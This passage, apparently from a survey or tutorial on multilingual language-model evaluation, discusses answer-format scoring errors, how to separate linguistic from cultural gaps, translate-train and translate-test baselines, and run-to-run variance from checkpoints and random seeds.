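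These scores also depend on the prompt. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 54.0% outside English on corrected MGSM in this study, but 98.5% in the study by Peter and colleagues. Neither paper explains the difference. A likely cause is that Peter and colleagues asked for reasoning steps and Bajpai and colleagues did not. Turning off Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning under the same prompt lowered its score from 98.2% to 55.6%, which supports this explanation. Haiku's English score in this study was also low, so its gap was only −1.3 points.

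### Tasks with many steps

All four suites test models one question and answer at a time, but people increasingly use language models as agents that carry out a series of actions. Bajpai and colleagues call for multilingual tests that resemble τ-bench, in which a model interacts with a user and uses software tools. They expect larger gaps on such tests because errors accumulate across steps.

A small gap in accuracy between languages could become a large one on tasks with many steps. Suppose that a task has 20 steps, that any mistake causes failure, and that mistakes are independent. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time in English and 97% of the time in Swahili will complete $0.99^{20} \approx 82\%$ of the tasks in English and $0.97^{20} \approx 54\%$ in Swahili, so a gap of two points per step becomes 28 points on whole tasks. Real agents can notice and repair some mistakes,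 which would reduce the difference, and an agent that reasons in English may need Swahili only to read the request and reply.

### A worked checklist for one evaluation

Suppose a model solves the same 240 of MGSM's 250 problems in English and French. In 24 of the French replies, it writes a correct answer of 1,000 or more in a French number format that the Kaggle code misreads. If $a$ is the share of problems solved and $r$ is the share of correct answers that the code can read, the score is $ar$. The score is $0.96 \times 1 = 96.0\%$ in English and $0.96 \times 0.9 = 86.4\%$ in French. The strict format rule causes the entire 9.6-point gap.

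The table shows what the two scoring rules would extract from several replies.

| End of the reply | Intended answer | Kaggle code | Rule from Peter and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Answer: 2,000" | 2000 | 2000 | 2000 |
| "Réponse: 2.000" | 2000 | 2 | 2000 |
| "Réponse: 2 000" | 2000 | 000 | 2000 |
| "Réponse: 18,00" | 18 | 1800 | 18 |
| "Answer: 18", to a French question | 18 | Nothing | 18 |
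| "Réponse: 18 (en 3 étapes)" | 18 | 3 | 3 |

Both rules fail on the last reply because it adds "in 3 steps" after the answer. Bajpai and colleagues found errors of this kind on MGSM, so they used language models as judges there too.

A researcher running this comparison can avoid most of these problems as follows.

1. Fix the prompt before the test. Record the language of the instructions, of any examples and of the requested reasoning, and give the model the same room to reason in both languages.
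2. Write correct answers by hand in every format that French speakers use, and run the scoring code on them. Repair the code until it accepts them all, then check that it still rejects wrong answers.
3. Save the complete replies. This makes it possible to rescore them under another rule without running the model again.
4. Score every reply with both a strict and a tolerant rule. If the gap changes, as it does here from 9.6 points to zero, report both figures and say which one measures mathematics.
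5. Count the replies from which the code extracts nothing, separately for each language. A high count in one language points to a format problem.
6. Have a French speaker read every problem that the model solved in English but not in French, and sort the failures into bad translations, misread answers and real mistakes.
7. Check a random sample of the problems that the model solved in both languages. Otherwise the corrections will remove only the errors that lower scores.
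8. Correct the faulty questions, rerun the whole test in both languages, and publish the prompt, the scoring code and the list of changes with the new scores.

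## Telling language differences from cultural differences

A train journey from 14:10 to 16:40 takes two and a half hours whether the question is in English or German, but the minimum age for buying beer is 21 in the United States and 16 in Germany. A model that answers "21" to a German speaker in Germany may have interpreted the German correctly but applied the wrong country's law. If a test builder had translated the question from an American exam and copied its answer, the scoring code would mark "21" as correct.

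A wrong answer about the train suggests a problem with German (linguistic shift), while a wrong answer about beer may come from cultural shift. More German text might fix the first error but not the second, so it helps to know how large a gap each kind of shift causes.

### Early evidence from sentiment

Before XNLI, researchers had found signs that cultural differences matter. Salameh, Mohammad and Kiritchenko reported in *Sentiment after Translation* (2015) that sentiment analysis of Arabic social media posts still gave competitive results after the posts were translated into English. Mohammad and colleagues continued this work in *How Translation Alters Sentiment* (2016), which Conneau and colleagues cite when they acknowledge that XNLI misses cultural differences.

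Conneau and colleagues also cite a 2016 study of psychological well-being on English and Spanish Twitter, in which Smith and colleagues compared weighted word lists built in each language with machine-translated ones. The lists built in the language itself performed substantially better, and correcting the translations by hand did not help, which suggested to Smith and colleagues that translation had lost cultural information. Conneau and colleagues go further and attribute most of the loss to culture. The result makes translation errors an unlikely cause, but it doesn't prove that the cause is cultural, because even a correct translation may be a rarer or more emotional word than the original.

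### Culturally sensitive questions in Global-MMLU

MMLU, the English exam that IrokoBench partly translated, contains many questions about American law and history. *Global MMLU* (Singh, Romanou and colleagues, 2024) measured how common such questions are. Its 200 annotators reviewed 2,850 of the English questions, 50 from each of 57 subjects, and marked those that required knowledge of a culture, a region or a dialect of English. At least three people reviewed each question, and a mark counted if at least half agreed.

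By this standard, 792 questions (28%) were culturally sensitive. Western culture accounted for 86.5% of those tied to a single culture, and African cultures for only 1.1%. Among those tied to a single region, 64.5% concerned North America and 20.4% Europe. A Yoruba translation of MMLU therefore partly tests a model's knowledge of the United States.

Singh and colleagues ranked 14 models on all 2,850 questions, then separately on the culturally sensitive and culturally agnostic ones. An average of 5.7 ranks per language changed on the sensitive questions and 3.4 on the agnostic ones. They conclude that cultural sensitivity strongly affects rankings, and recommend reporting the two scores separately.

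The rankings are weaker evidence than they seem. The agnostic questions make up 72% of the full sample, so a ranking based on them is bound to resemble the overall ranking. The sensitive subset is smaller, which makes its rankings noisier, and 56% of its questions are from the humanities, compared with 10% of the agnostic ones. A model that is good at the humanities could rank higher on the sensitive questions without knowing more about any culture. The difference in subjects also helps to explain why models scored higher on those questions. Comparing the results with random subsets of the same size and subject mix would show how much of the change in rankings is due to culture.

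### Translating figures of speech back into English

Kabra, Liu and colleagues (2023) tried to measure language and cultural shifts separately in *Multi-lingual and Multi-cultural Figurative Language Understanding*. They first machine-translated an English collection of figurative expressions. In a sample of 100 per language, they judged 17% of the French and Japanese translations and 20% of the Hindi ones culturally irrelevant. The English expression "as classic as pancakes for breakfast" wouldn't suggest "very classic" to most people in Japan.

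Kabra and colleagues asked native speakers of seven languages to write figurative expressions in their own language, such as the Kannada for "It was crispy like a dosa". For each expression, a model had to choose between two meanings, so guessing would score 50%. They fine-tuned XLM-R on English examples and tested it on the original expressions and on machine translations of them into English. It scored 81.5% on a separate set of English expressions. They attributed the gain from translation to language, and the remaining gap to 81.5% to "concept shift", a change in the ideas that people use in comparisons.

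| Language | Original | Translated into English | Attributed to language | Attributed to concept shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 67.6% | 67.8% | 0.2 | 13.7 |
| Indonesian | 78.1% | 77.5% | −0.6 | 4.0 |
| Javanese | 60.9% | 68.1% | 7.2 | 13.4 |
| Kannada | 58.1% | 63.7% | 5.6 | 17.8 |
| Sundanese | 60.4% | 70.1% | 9.7 | 11.4 |
| Swahili | 58.2% | 75.3% | 17.1 | 6.2 |

Swahili is the only language for which the language column is larger. Kabra and colleagues point out that the objects in the Swahili comparisons overlapped most with those in the English ones, partly because both sets often referred to nature and Christianity.

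Kabra and colleagues call both columns upper bounds because of translation errors. But these errors lower the score after translation, so the concept shift column is an upper bound while the language column is too small. The concept shift column also includes any difference in difficulty between the English expressions and the others, since different people wrote them.

They also looked at individual items, pooling the languages:

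| Original | After translation | Share of items | Likely reason | Other possible reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 53.06% | The item is easy | Lucky guesses |
| Wrong | Right | 19.09% | The model struggles with the language | A lucky guess, or a translation that explains the expression |
| Right | Wrong | 15.52% | The translation lost the meaning | A lucky guess the first time, or knowledge that is easier to recall in the original language |
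| Wrong | Wrong | 12.33% | The item is hard or refers to something local | Poor reading of the original followed by a bad translation |

Translation errors make these readings less reliable because they can move an item from one row to another. Suppose a model can't read a Kannada sentence but would understand the comparison in English. The item belongs in the second row, but a bad translation can put it in the last row, where it looks like a gap in cultural knowledge.

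Guessing also affects these shares. If the model guessed independently both times on about half of the items, a quarter of those guesses would fall in each row, or about 12.33% of all items. Guessing could then account for the whole last row, leaving only 6.8 points in the second row and 3.2 in the third for other causes. This is an extreme case, but it shows that a single wrong answer reveals little when there are only two options. The shares are also approximate, since they imply that XLM-R scored 68.6% before translation, while the same paper gives its overall accuracy as 64.0%.

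### A two-by-two design

A fuller test varies the language of the questions and the community they come from separately. Suppose that a researcher collects questions in the United States and in Kenya, asks each set in English and in Swahili, and gets these invented scores:

| Origin of the questions | Asked in English | Asked in Swahili |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 90% | 78% |
| Kenya | 70% | 66% |

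Each comparison answers a different question.

- **90% against 78%** gives the cost of using Swahili for American content. XNLI and other tests translated from English measure this.
- **70% against 66%** gives the cost of using Swahili for Kenyan content.
- **90% against 70%** gives the effect of changing the content while the language stays English.
- **78% against 66%** gives the effect of changing the content while the language stays Swahili.
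- **90% against 66%** changes both at once, as happens when a researcher compares an American exam in English with a Kenyan exam in Swahili.

The last difference, 24 points, can be divided between language and content in more than one way. Changing the language first attributes 12 points to language and 12 to content, while changing the content first attributes 4 to language and 20 to content. Averaging the two gives 8 for language and 16 for content, but this is only a convention. The order matters because switching to Swahili lowers the score by 12 points on American questions and only 4 on Kenyan ones. One possible explanation is that the model recalls Kenyan facts relatively better in Swahili.

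Kabra and colleagues tested three of the four cells, leaving out the English expressions translated into the other languages. Under their method, 20 of the 24 points here would therefore count as an effect of content.

Comparisons between rows also require questions of similar difficulty. If Americans scored 95% on the American questions and Kenyans scored 89% on the Kenyan ones, about 6 points of the content effect might be due to harder questions rather than the model. Comparisons within a row avoid this problem if the translations are good, because the questions are the same.

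### Local exams in INCLUDE

*INCLUDE* (Romanou, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) collects exam questions originally written in 44 languages, rather than translations of an English exam. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury and colleagues, 2026) has over 220,000 questions in 91 languages from 86 countries, each with an English translation. Researchers can therefore do much of the two-by-two comparison with real exams.

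Romanou and colleagues divide the questions into four types. Region-agnostic questions, such as those in mathematics, have the same answer everywhere. The answers to region-conditional questions, such as those about speed limits, depend on the country. Region-anchored questions are about widely documented facts about a place, and region-embedded questions are about facts found mainly in local sources, such as folk practices.

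GPT-5.5 assigned the types and translated the questions. Two people independently classified a sample of 100 questions and agreed on 76%. GPT-5.5 agreed with them on 79.5% on average, so the types are usable, but the boundaries between them are not always clear.

The 2026 results below are averages over all the languages.

| Model | Agnostic, original language | Agnostic, English | Embedded, original language | Embedded, English |
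|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.1% | 75.5% | 75.2% | 63.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.7% | 76.0% | 72.5% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.0% | 76.0% | 67.0% | 60.8% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 70.9% | 72.1% | 57.0% | 51.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 64.3% | 71.6% | 43.1% | 45.1% |

Qwen 3 32B, an open-weight model, scored 7.3 points higher on region-agnostic questions when they were in English, so it had some trouble with the original languages. English raised its score on region-embedded questions by only 2 points, and even in English it scored 26.5 points lower on these than on the region-agnostic ones. Language alone is therefore unlikely to explain its poor results on local knowledge.

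GPT-5.5 did better in the original languages, by 2.7 points on agnostic questions and 9.1 on embedded ones. This fits ECLeKTic's evidence that models recall some facts more easily in the language they learned them in. But nobody checked all the translations, and local terms may be especially hard to translate. Language and linguistics is also the largest subject in INCLUDE-2.0, with 28,000 questions, and a question about Telugu spelling may make little sense in English.

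To check whether regional facts are especially hard to recall outside English, Romanou and colleagues took the questions a model answered correctly in English and measured the share it got wrong in the original language. Qwen 3 32B missed 32.7% of the questions about a region and 26.9% of those with no regional content, and this 5.8-point difference was the largest for any model. Most of the loss therefore occurs even when a question has no regional content, which suggests general difficulty with the language.

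They also looked for region-anchored and region-embedded questions on which 23 models together did no better than chance in either language. These made up 13.6% of all region-anchored and region-embedded questions, but 34.2% of those for Ghana and 30.0% of those for Nigeria. Pooling many models reduces the effect of lucky guesses, so this is better evidence of missing knowledge than the last row in the figurative-language study. However, the models did significantly worse than chance on about half of the Ghanaian and Nigerian questions in this group, which could be due to a tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key.

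A language can also span several countries, so it is an unreliable guide to culture. Asking in Chinese instead of English raised average accuracy by 3.6 points on questions about mainland China but lowered it by 1.2 points on questions about Hong Kong. The prompts named the country each question came from, so the scores don't show whether a model would tell a German user the drinking age in Germany without being told where the user lives.

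### Everyday knowledge in Global PIQA

Exams favour knowledge that schools and licensing bodies test. *Global PIQA* (2025) instead covers everyday common sense, such as how to prepare a local dish. It had contributions from more than 350 researchers in over 65 countries. One part has 100 locally written questions in each of 136 language varieties, and about 60% of them are culturally specific. The other part has 103 questions that were written to be as culturally neutral as possible and translated from English into 131 varieties.

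In the 2026 results, some commercial models averaged over 90% on both parts. Gemma 4 31B, the best open-weight model tested, averaged 84.9% on the local questions and 82.4% on the translated ones. It might seem to know local customs better than neutral facts, but the local questions have two options and the translated ones have four. With $s$ for the score and $c$ for the score expected from guessing, a simple correction is

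$$\frac{s-c}{1-c}.$$

This gives 69.8% for the local questions and 76.5% for the translated ones, which reverses the order.

The best scores in Lingala were 92% on the translated questions and 72% on the local ones. In Plateau Malagasy, they were 95% and 76%. The researchers interpret these drops as a sign that the models' cultural knowledge is weaker than their linguistic ability. But in Isoko, a Nigerian language, the best scores were 60% on the translated questions and 96% on the local ones. A model that struggles to read Isoko is unlikely to understand Isoko customs so well, so the local questions were probably easier. The researchers acknowledge that difficulty varies a great deal between languages. The drops in Lingala and Malagasy may therefore also reflect the difficulty of the questions.

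### Whether language and culture can be separated

All of these methods assume that a question's content can stay the same while its language changes. One objection is that a community's language contains part of its culture, so every translation changes the content. Kabra and colleagues mention that Hindi speakers describe happiness as coldness spreading in the heart, while English speakers would say that something warmed their heart. A literal translation suggests the wrong feeling, but replacing "cold" with "warm" removes the difference the test was supposed to measure.

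Even some of the neutral questions in *Global PIQA* depended on vocabulary that not every language has. The researchers dropped a question about melting and dissolving sugar because at least 25 of the language varieties use the same verb for both. The Urhobo translator had to borrow words for blue and yellow, and two questions about compass directions had no Ekpeye version because the language has no terms for north, south, east or west.

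People also disagree about what counts as culture. The annotators in the figurative language study often classified facts about their own culture as common sense, while the English-speaking researchers saw them as culturally specific. This may be why XLM-R scored almost as well on the expressions marked as cultural (61.7%) as overall (64.0%).

These examples make it doubtful that anyone can say exactly how much of a gap is due to culture, but a developer can choose a remedy without an exact figure. In the figurative language study, machine-translating the input raised XLM-R's accuracy by 17.1 points in Swahili and 0.2 points in Hindi. A developer using that model would have good reason to translate Swahili input and look for another remedy in Hindi, whether they called the remaining gap linguistic or cultural.

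If a model answers general questions well in a language but fails on local ones, even when they are asked in English, it probably needs local sources. A handful of examples is unlikely to be enough. In the figurative language study, adding up to 50 labelled pairs in the target language usually raised accuracy by less than a percentage point, probably because the cultural references rarely repeated. When the right answer depends on the country, as with the legal age for buying beer, the developer can have the model ask where the user lives.

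## Baselines a zero-shot score should be compared with

mBERT averaged 65.4% on XNLI in XTREME after training on English labels alone. Guessing would score 33.3%, so some of what the model learned had transferred, but the score doesn't show whether zero-shot transfer is a good way to get a classifier for Thai. When Hu and colleagues machine-translated the English training data into each target language and trained the same model on the translations, the average rose to 74.6%.

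Researchers made such comparisons before multilingual encoders existed. *Cross-Lingual Adaptation using Structural Correspondence Learning* (2010) compared its method with a classifier that read machine-translated test documents, and treated training on the target language as an upper bound. Four comparisons are now common:

| Comparison | What it needs | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Translate-train | A system that translates out of English, and new training | Whether zero-shot transfer beats translating the labelled data once |
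| Translate-test | A system that translates every input into English | Whether a multilingual model beats an English model with a translator |
| A few labelled examples | Speakers to label perhaps 1,000 items | How much labelling zero-shot transfer saves |
| Full in-language training | Often thousands of labelled items in the target language | How much the lack of target-language labels costs |

### The comparisons in XTREME

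The 2020 results below are averages that include English. Question answering is scored by F1.

| Method | Model | XNLI | XQuAD | TyDiQA-GoldP | POS | NER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | mBERT | 65.4 | 64.5 | 59.7 | 71.5 | 62.2 |
| Zero-shot | XLM-R | 79.2 | 76.6 | 65.1 | 73.8 | 65.4 |
| Translate-train | mBERT | 74.6 | 70.0 | 55.1 | – | – |
| Translate-test | English BERT-Large | 76.8 | 76.3 | 72.1 | – | – |
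| 1,000 target examples | mBERT | – | – | 58.7 | 87.6 | 77.9 |
| Full target data | mBERT | – | – | 74.5 | 89.8 | 88.3 |

Comparing two rows isolates the effect of the method only if both use the same model. Translate-test beat translate-train by 2.2 points on XNLI, but it used a larger, English-only model. The published averages and transfer gaps imply that this larger model scored about 83% in English, compared with 81% for the translate-train model, so most of the lead was already present in English, where nothing was translated. XLM-R's zero-shot score is higher than both, but XLM-R is a better model than mBERT, so the comparison does not show that translation is useless.

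Translate-train lowered mBERT's score on TyDiQA-GoldP. The training procedure has to find each translated answer in the translated passage, and errors in this step may do more harm because the task has only 3,696 English training questions. Training on the translations into all languages together raised the score to 64.2.

A thousand labelled examples had very different effects on the three tasks. In tagging, they gave 88% of the improvement that the full target data gave. Hu and colleagues describe a similar effect in named entity recognition, but there the examples gave only 60% of the improvement and left the model 10 points below the one trained on the full data. At the speed of MasakhaNER 2.0's annotators, one person would need about five hours to label 1,000 sentences, so a developer who skips this step for a tagger gives up a large improvement to save little time.

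On TyDiQA-GoldP, models trained on 1,000 target-language examples scored a point lower than zero-shot transfer on F1 but 2.6 points higher on exact match (46.5 against 43.9). The zero-shot model was trained on more than three times as many labelled questions, all in English. This suggests that a large English dataset can be as useful as a small one in the target language, but it doesn't show that target-language labels are less useful per question.

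The score from full in-language training isn't an upper bound either, because adding training data from other languages can raise it. mBERT scored 77.6 on TyDiQA-GoldP when fine-tuned on all the languages' data together, compared with 74.5 when fine-tuned on each language separately.

### When the translator and the English model improve

Artetxe, Goswami and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Machine Translation for Cross-lingual Classification*, argue that researchers had underestimated translate-test by using weak translations. They improved the method by fine-tuning NLLB, an open translation model, to translate all parts of an item together, and by adding back-translated English to the classifier's training data.

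| Method | Model | XNLI | Amazon reviews | XCOPA | Average of six tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | XLM-R | 80.1 | 60.6 | 69.1 | 69.6 |
| Translate-train | XLM-R | 84.3 | 60.8 | 67.6 | 70.9 |
| Improved translate-test | XLM-R | 84.6 | 58.8 | 69.0 | 70.8 |
| Improved translate-test | RoBERTa | 85.9 | 59.1 | 75.7 | 72.9 |
| Improved translate-test | DeBERTaV3 | 86.7 | 59.2 | 81.3 | 76.2 |

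Translate-train and translate-test tied when both used XLM-R. The last row's 5.3-point lead over translate-train comes from using a better English-only model. This is a real advantage of translate-test, since developers can use whatever English model is best at the time.

The advantage depends on the task. To find out why, Artetxe and colleagues estimated separate causes of the transfer gap from English test sets and their machine translations. Let $T$ and $E$ be the English training and test data, and $T_{bt}$ and $E_{bt}$ the same data after translation into another language and back. The loss from one translation step is then

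$$\Delta_{\text{info}} = \frac{\mathrm{acc}(T,E) - \mathrm{acc}(T_{bt},E_{bt})}{2}.$$

Dividing by two assumes that translation loses equally much in both directions, which is doubtful for a language such as Oromo, which may be harder to translate into than out of. Similar differences between scores estimate how much worse a multilingual model is in English than an English-only one, and how much it loses by reading another language. On XStoryCloze, where the task is to choose the right ending to a short story, the largest loss came from the multilingual model being worse in English. On Amazon reviews, this loss was absent, so translate-test added translation errors without any benefit to offset them.

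Translation quality matters more for translate-test than for translate-train, because in translate-test the errors fall on the test items themselves. Replacing XNLI's official machine translations with NLLB's raised translate-test scores by 3.1 points and translate-train scores by 0.2.

The difference is larger in low-resource languages. Ebing and Glavaš (2023), in *To Translate or Not to Translate*, compared NLLB with Google Translate on the Aymara, Guaraní and Quechua parts of AmericasNLI. With XLM-R as the classifier, switching from NLLB to Google Translate raised translate-test accuracy from 52.9% to 64.8% but translate-train accuracy only from 62.9% to 63.1%, which put translate-test ahead.

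For languages that NLLB doesn't cover, Ebing and Glavaš substituted the most similar language it does cover. Averaged over three tests, translate-train into related languages scored 60.5, zero-shot transfer 54.1 and translate-test 46.3. Training on a related language still helps the model, but translating a language as if it were a related one produces poor English.

### Whether English is the right source

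A zero-shot score also depends on the language of the labelled data. MasakhaNER 2.0 showed how much a well-chosen source language can help a single African language. In *Revisiting the Primacy of English in Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer*, Turc, Lee and colleagues looked for a source language that transfers well to many languages at once. They used machine translations of the English training data so that every source language had the same content. XNLI and PAWS-X already included these translations. They translated the question-answering data themselves and kept only the questions whose answers they could find in every translation.

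They defined relative transfer from a source $S$ to a target $T$ as

$$Z(S \to T) = \frac{\text{score on } T \text{ after training on } S}{\text{score on } T \text{ after training on } T}.$$

Relative transfer is a model's zero-shot score divided by its score after training on the target language. For XNLI's non-English targets, the denominator is a translate-train score, because the target-language training data are machine translations. With English as the source, mBERT's relative transfer was 95.7% for Spanish and 81.2% for Swahili. The ratio can exceed 100%, as it did when mT5 scored slightly better on French after training on Russian than after training on French.

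Training on German instead of English raised average relative transfer on XNLI by 2.0 points for mBERT and 2.2 for mT5, and training on Russian raised it by 1.6 and 2.5. But German was worse than English for Swahili with mBERT, and English was the best of the three source languages for question answering with mT5.

Surprisingly, a machine translation of English data worked better for training than the original. Turc and colleagues tested whether machine translation itself was responsible by training instead on human and machine translations of XNLI's test items. German beat English by 1.2 points with human translations and 0.6 with machine translations, so they concluded that German's advantage was not a lucky side effect of machine translation.

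All of XNLI's non-English test items are human translations, and English was the only source language whose training data had not been translated. In the 2020 study of translation artifacts, training on translated data raised XNLI scores, so much of the advantage of German and Russian as source languages may come from their training data being translated. Training on back-translated English would test this.

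In one experiment, Turc and colleagues gave the languages equivalent training data by machine-translating Finnish questions into English, German and Russian. With the standard mT5, English then beat German by 4.8 F1 points and Russian by 10.2 on the other languages. This doesn't settle whether English is the best source for classification, since it was already mT5's best source for question answering. Developers can still easily try German or Russian training data, but they should check any gain on text that speakers wrote in the target language.

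### Translating a prompt into English

A large language model can translate a question itself before answering it. In *No One Fits All*, Wu, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave DeepSeek-v3.1 exam questions from Global-MMLU in ten languages. They either wrote the whole prompt in the question's language or told the model, in English, to translate the question and then solve it.

| Language | Prompt in the question's language | Translate into English first |
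|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| German | 84.6% | 85.5% |
| Bengali | 79.9% | 83.0% |
| Swahili | 71.7% | 79.2% |
| Yoruba | 39.0% | 61.6% |
| Korean | 36.1% | 84.8% |

Translation made little difference in Chinese and German but helped considerably in Swahili and Yoruba. The average gain across the ten languages was 9.3 points, or 4.9 without Korean. Wu and colleagues suggest that the gain in Korean was so large because the model saw very little Korean in training. This is hard to believe, since the model can translate the Korean questions well enough to score 84.8%. More likely causes are the Korean instructions, which came from Google Translate, or the code that extracts the answers.

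The language of the instructions may explain some of the other gains. In a separate comparison of six prompts, the score on Yoruba questions was 45.2% with Yoruba instructions, 64.4% with English instructions and no request to translate, and 64.0% with translation. Translate-test should therefore be compared with a prompt that keeps the question in its original language and changes only the instructions.

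English instructions aren't always better. *Cross-Lingual Prompt Steerability* (2025) found them slightly worse than instructions in the question's language, across three models and three benchmarks. In *The Role of Prompt Language and Translation-Theory-Driven Prompts in Large Language Models* (2026), the language of the prompt made almost no difference to the quality of GPT-5.2's Spanish–Chinese news translations. Both languages are high-resource, so one would expect the effect to be smallest here.

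The benefit of translation also varies by model. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Fact-Checking LLMs on Multilingual Evidence* (2026), translating Romanian claims into English raised a Llama model's accuracy from 17.89% to 50.53%, still far below its 80% accuracy on English claims. A Qwen model gained only 8.4 points from translation.

Translating culturally specific questions can lower scores. In *CulturALL* (2026), the score on English translations of the prompts was 36.40%, which was 8.08% lower than on the originals. The paper suggests that translation loses cultural context, though ordinary translation errors could have the same effect. Some questions have no usable translation, so *MultiNRC* (2025), a test of reasoning in several languages, leaves riddles and wordplay out of its English version.

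Another option is to translate only part of the prompt. Mondshine, Paz-Argaman and Tsarfaty (2025), in *Beyond English*, tried up to 24 combinations of languages for the instructions, the text, the examples and the output, and report that partial translation consistently beat translating everything or nothing. Their evidence is weaker than it looks, because they compared the best combination with two others from the same set, and the best can't score lower than either. A more useful result is that, on questions whose answer is a phrase in the passage, GPT-3.5 tended to do better when the passage stayed in its original language, in all 11 languages tested.

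Labelled examples can also go into the prompt. For low-resource languages, *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) found that examples in the question's own language worked better than machine-translated ones, although translating the question into English sometimes worked better still.

### Which comparison settles which claim

A developer should choose the baseline according to the claim, and keep the model the same unless the claim is about whole systems.

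| Claim | Baseline | The claim holds if |
|---|---|---|
| "English labels are enough for this language" | The same model with full in-language training | The two scores are close |
| "Labelling local data isn't worth the money" | The same model with as many local examples as the budget allows | The local examples add little |
| "This method improves cross-lingual transfer" | Translate-train with the same model | The method scores higher, including on text that speakers wrote |
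| "We need a multilingual model" | Translate-test with the best affordable English model and translator | The multilingual model scores higher, or is close and costs less to run |
| "German is a better source than English" | English training data translated into another language and back | German still scores higher |
| "Users should write to this model in English" | The original question with instructions in each language | The translated question beats both versions |

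If the budget allows only one baseline for a low-resource language, training on a small labelled set is usually the best choice. It works where no translator covers the language, and the developer can hold some of the items out of training to test every other method.

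## Choosing a checkpoint and counting random seeds

Comparing a zero-shot score with a baseline assumes that repeating the experiment would give about the same score. This is usually true in English, but in the target languages the scores of two runs with the same data and settings can differ by more than the improvements that papers report.

One reason is the choice of checkpoint. Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at intervals during fine-tuning and normally test the one that scores best on a development set, which is labelled data held out of training. Strict zero-shot rules allow only an English development set, and a checkpoint that does well in English may not do well in Thai. The other reason is the random seed, a number that determines the starting values of the model's output layer and the order of the training examples.

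### Ten runs of the same experiment

*Don't Use English Dev* (Keung, Lu and colleagues, 2020) compared four papers' mBERT results on MLDoc, the balanced set of Reuters stories that Schwenk and Li created. All four papers started from the same pretrained model, and their English accuracies were between 93.2% and 94.2%. Their Japanese accuracies ranged from 56.5% to 73.2%, a difference of 16.7 points. The gap between the highest and lowest scores was 10.7 points in Chinese and 10.4 in French, and no paper had the best score in every language.

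Keung and colleagues then fine-tuned mBERT ten times on each of two tasks, changing only the seed. For each run, they tested the checkpoint with the best English development score. The table gives the English development scores and some of the target-language test scores.

| Task | Language | Lowest | Highest | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLDoc | English | 96.8% | 97.7% | 0.9 |
| MLDoc | Spanish | 77.7% | 82.3% | 4.6 |
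| MLDoc | Japanese | 60.6% | 67.7% | 7.1 |
| MLDoc | French | 63.4% | 78.4% | 15.0 |
| XNLI | English | 81.9% | 82.8% | 0.9 |
| XNLI | Turkish | 60.3% | 61.9% | 1.6 |
| XNLI | Urdu | 56.3% | 60.2% | 3.9 |
| XNLI | Thai | 51.0% | 55.3% | 4.3 |

To test whether English scores help in choosing a checkpoint, they drew random pairs of checkpoints whose target-language test accuracy differed by at least half a point. They then counted how often the checkpoint that was better in the target language also had the higher English development score. This share, which they call directional agreement, would be 0.5 by chance. On XNLI it was 0.88 for French and 0.76 for Spanish, but 0.44 for Swahili, 0.42 for Vietnamese and 0.35 for Turkish. In the Turkish pairs, the checkpoint that was better in English was usually worse in Turkish. Noise in the Turkish test cannot be the main cause, because a Turkish development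 set gave an agreement of 0.85.

Directional agreement doesn't measure how much a wrong choice lowers the score. When Keung and colleagues used Vietnamese labels to choose among the checkpoints of all ten runs, they reached 71.4%, only 0.1 points above the best checkpoint selected with English labels. In Thai, directional agreement was higher, at 0.56, yet using Thai labels raised the best score by two points, from 55.3% to 57.3%.

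### Why English scores hide the difference

Keung and colleagues attribute the low agreement to forgetting, in which a model fine-tuned only on English loses some of what it learned about other languages in pretraining. In one MLDoc run, Japanese accuracy fell while English accuracy rose. On XNLI, Turkish accuracy declined somewhat as training continued. XNLI has the same items translated across languages, so a difference in content cannot explain the Turkish result.

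In *Zero-shot Cross-lingual Transfer is Under-specified Optimization*, Wu, Van Durme and Dredze (2022) doubt that forgetting is the whole explanation. They point out that training methods designed to preserve a model's multilingual abilities improve transfer but do not close the gap. In their view, many settings of a model's weights fit the English labels equally well, and only some of them also work in the target language.

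An invented model with two weights, $w_1$ and $w_2$, shows how this could happen. Suppose that its errors in English and Thai are

$$L_{\text{en}} = (w_1-1)^2, \qquad L_{\text{th}} = (w_1-1)^2 + (w_2-1)^2.$$

Training on English moves $w_1$ to 1 but gives no information about $w_2$. Every run ends with zero English error, while its Thai error depends on that run's $w_2$, so no amount of English development data would show which run is best in Thai.

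To look for such directions in real models, Wu and colleagues trained one model on source-language labels only, with weights $\theta_{\text{src}}$, and another on labels in both the source and target languages, with weights $\theta_{\text{both}}$. The two started from the same weights. They then blended them:

$$\theta(\alpha) = \alpha\,\theta_{\text{both}} + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{src}}.$$

At $\alpha = 0$ the blend is the zero-shot model, and at $\alpha = 1$ it is the model trained with target-language labels. The experiments covered four tasks, using mBERT and XLM-R, with English or Arabic as the source and eight target languages. As $\alpha$ increased, source-language performance stayed about equally high, apart from slight dips with mBERT, while target-language performance rose smoothly and almost linearly.

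They also blended in a third model, trained only on the target language, and mapped the error over the resulting plane. The zero-shot model lay on a flat part of the source-language surface but on a slope of the target-language surface. A small change in the weights, such as one a new seed might cause, would therefore hardly affect the English score but could noticeably raise or lower the target-language score. The target-language surface was flatter for XLM-R than for mBERT, which fits XLM-R's better transfer.

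These maps cover only a line and a plane in a space with one dimension for each of the model's millions of weights. They are good evidence that English labels leave important directions undetermined, but they do not rule out forgetting, which may be one way a model drifts along such a direction.

### How many runs a comparison needs

XNLI has about 5,000 test items per language. If two models each score about 70%, and we treat their scores as independent, the 95% margin for the difference is

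$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{2 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}{5000}} \approx 0.018,$$

or 1.8 points. A researcher whose new method scores 2.5 points higher in Thai than the old one could therefore report a statistically significant improvement. But Keung and colleagues found a range of 4.3 points in Thai without changing the method at all. The significance test only shows that these two trained models would probably still differ on new items. It gives no information about what would happen if the researcher trained them again. Testing both models on the same items usually narrows the margin, which makes a lucky seed even more likely to pass.

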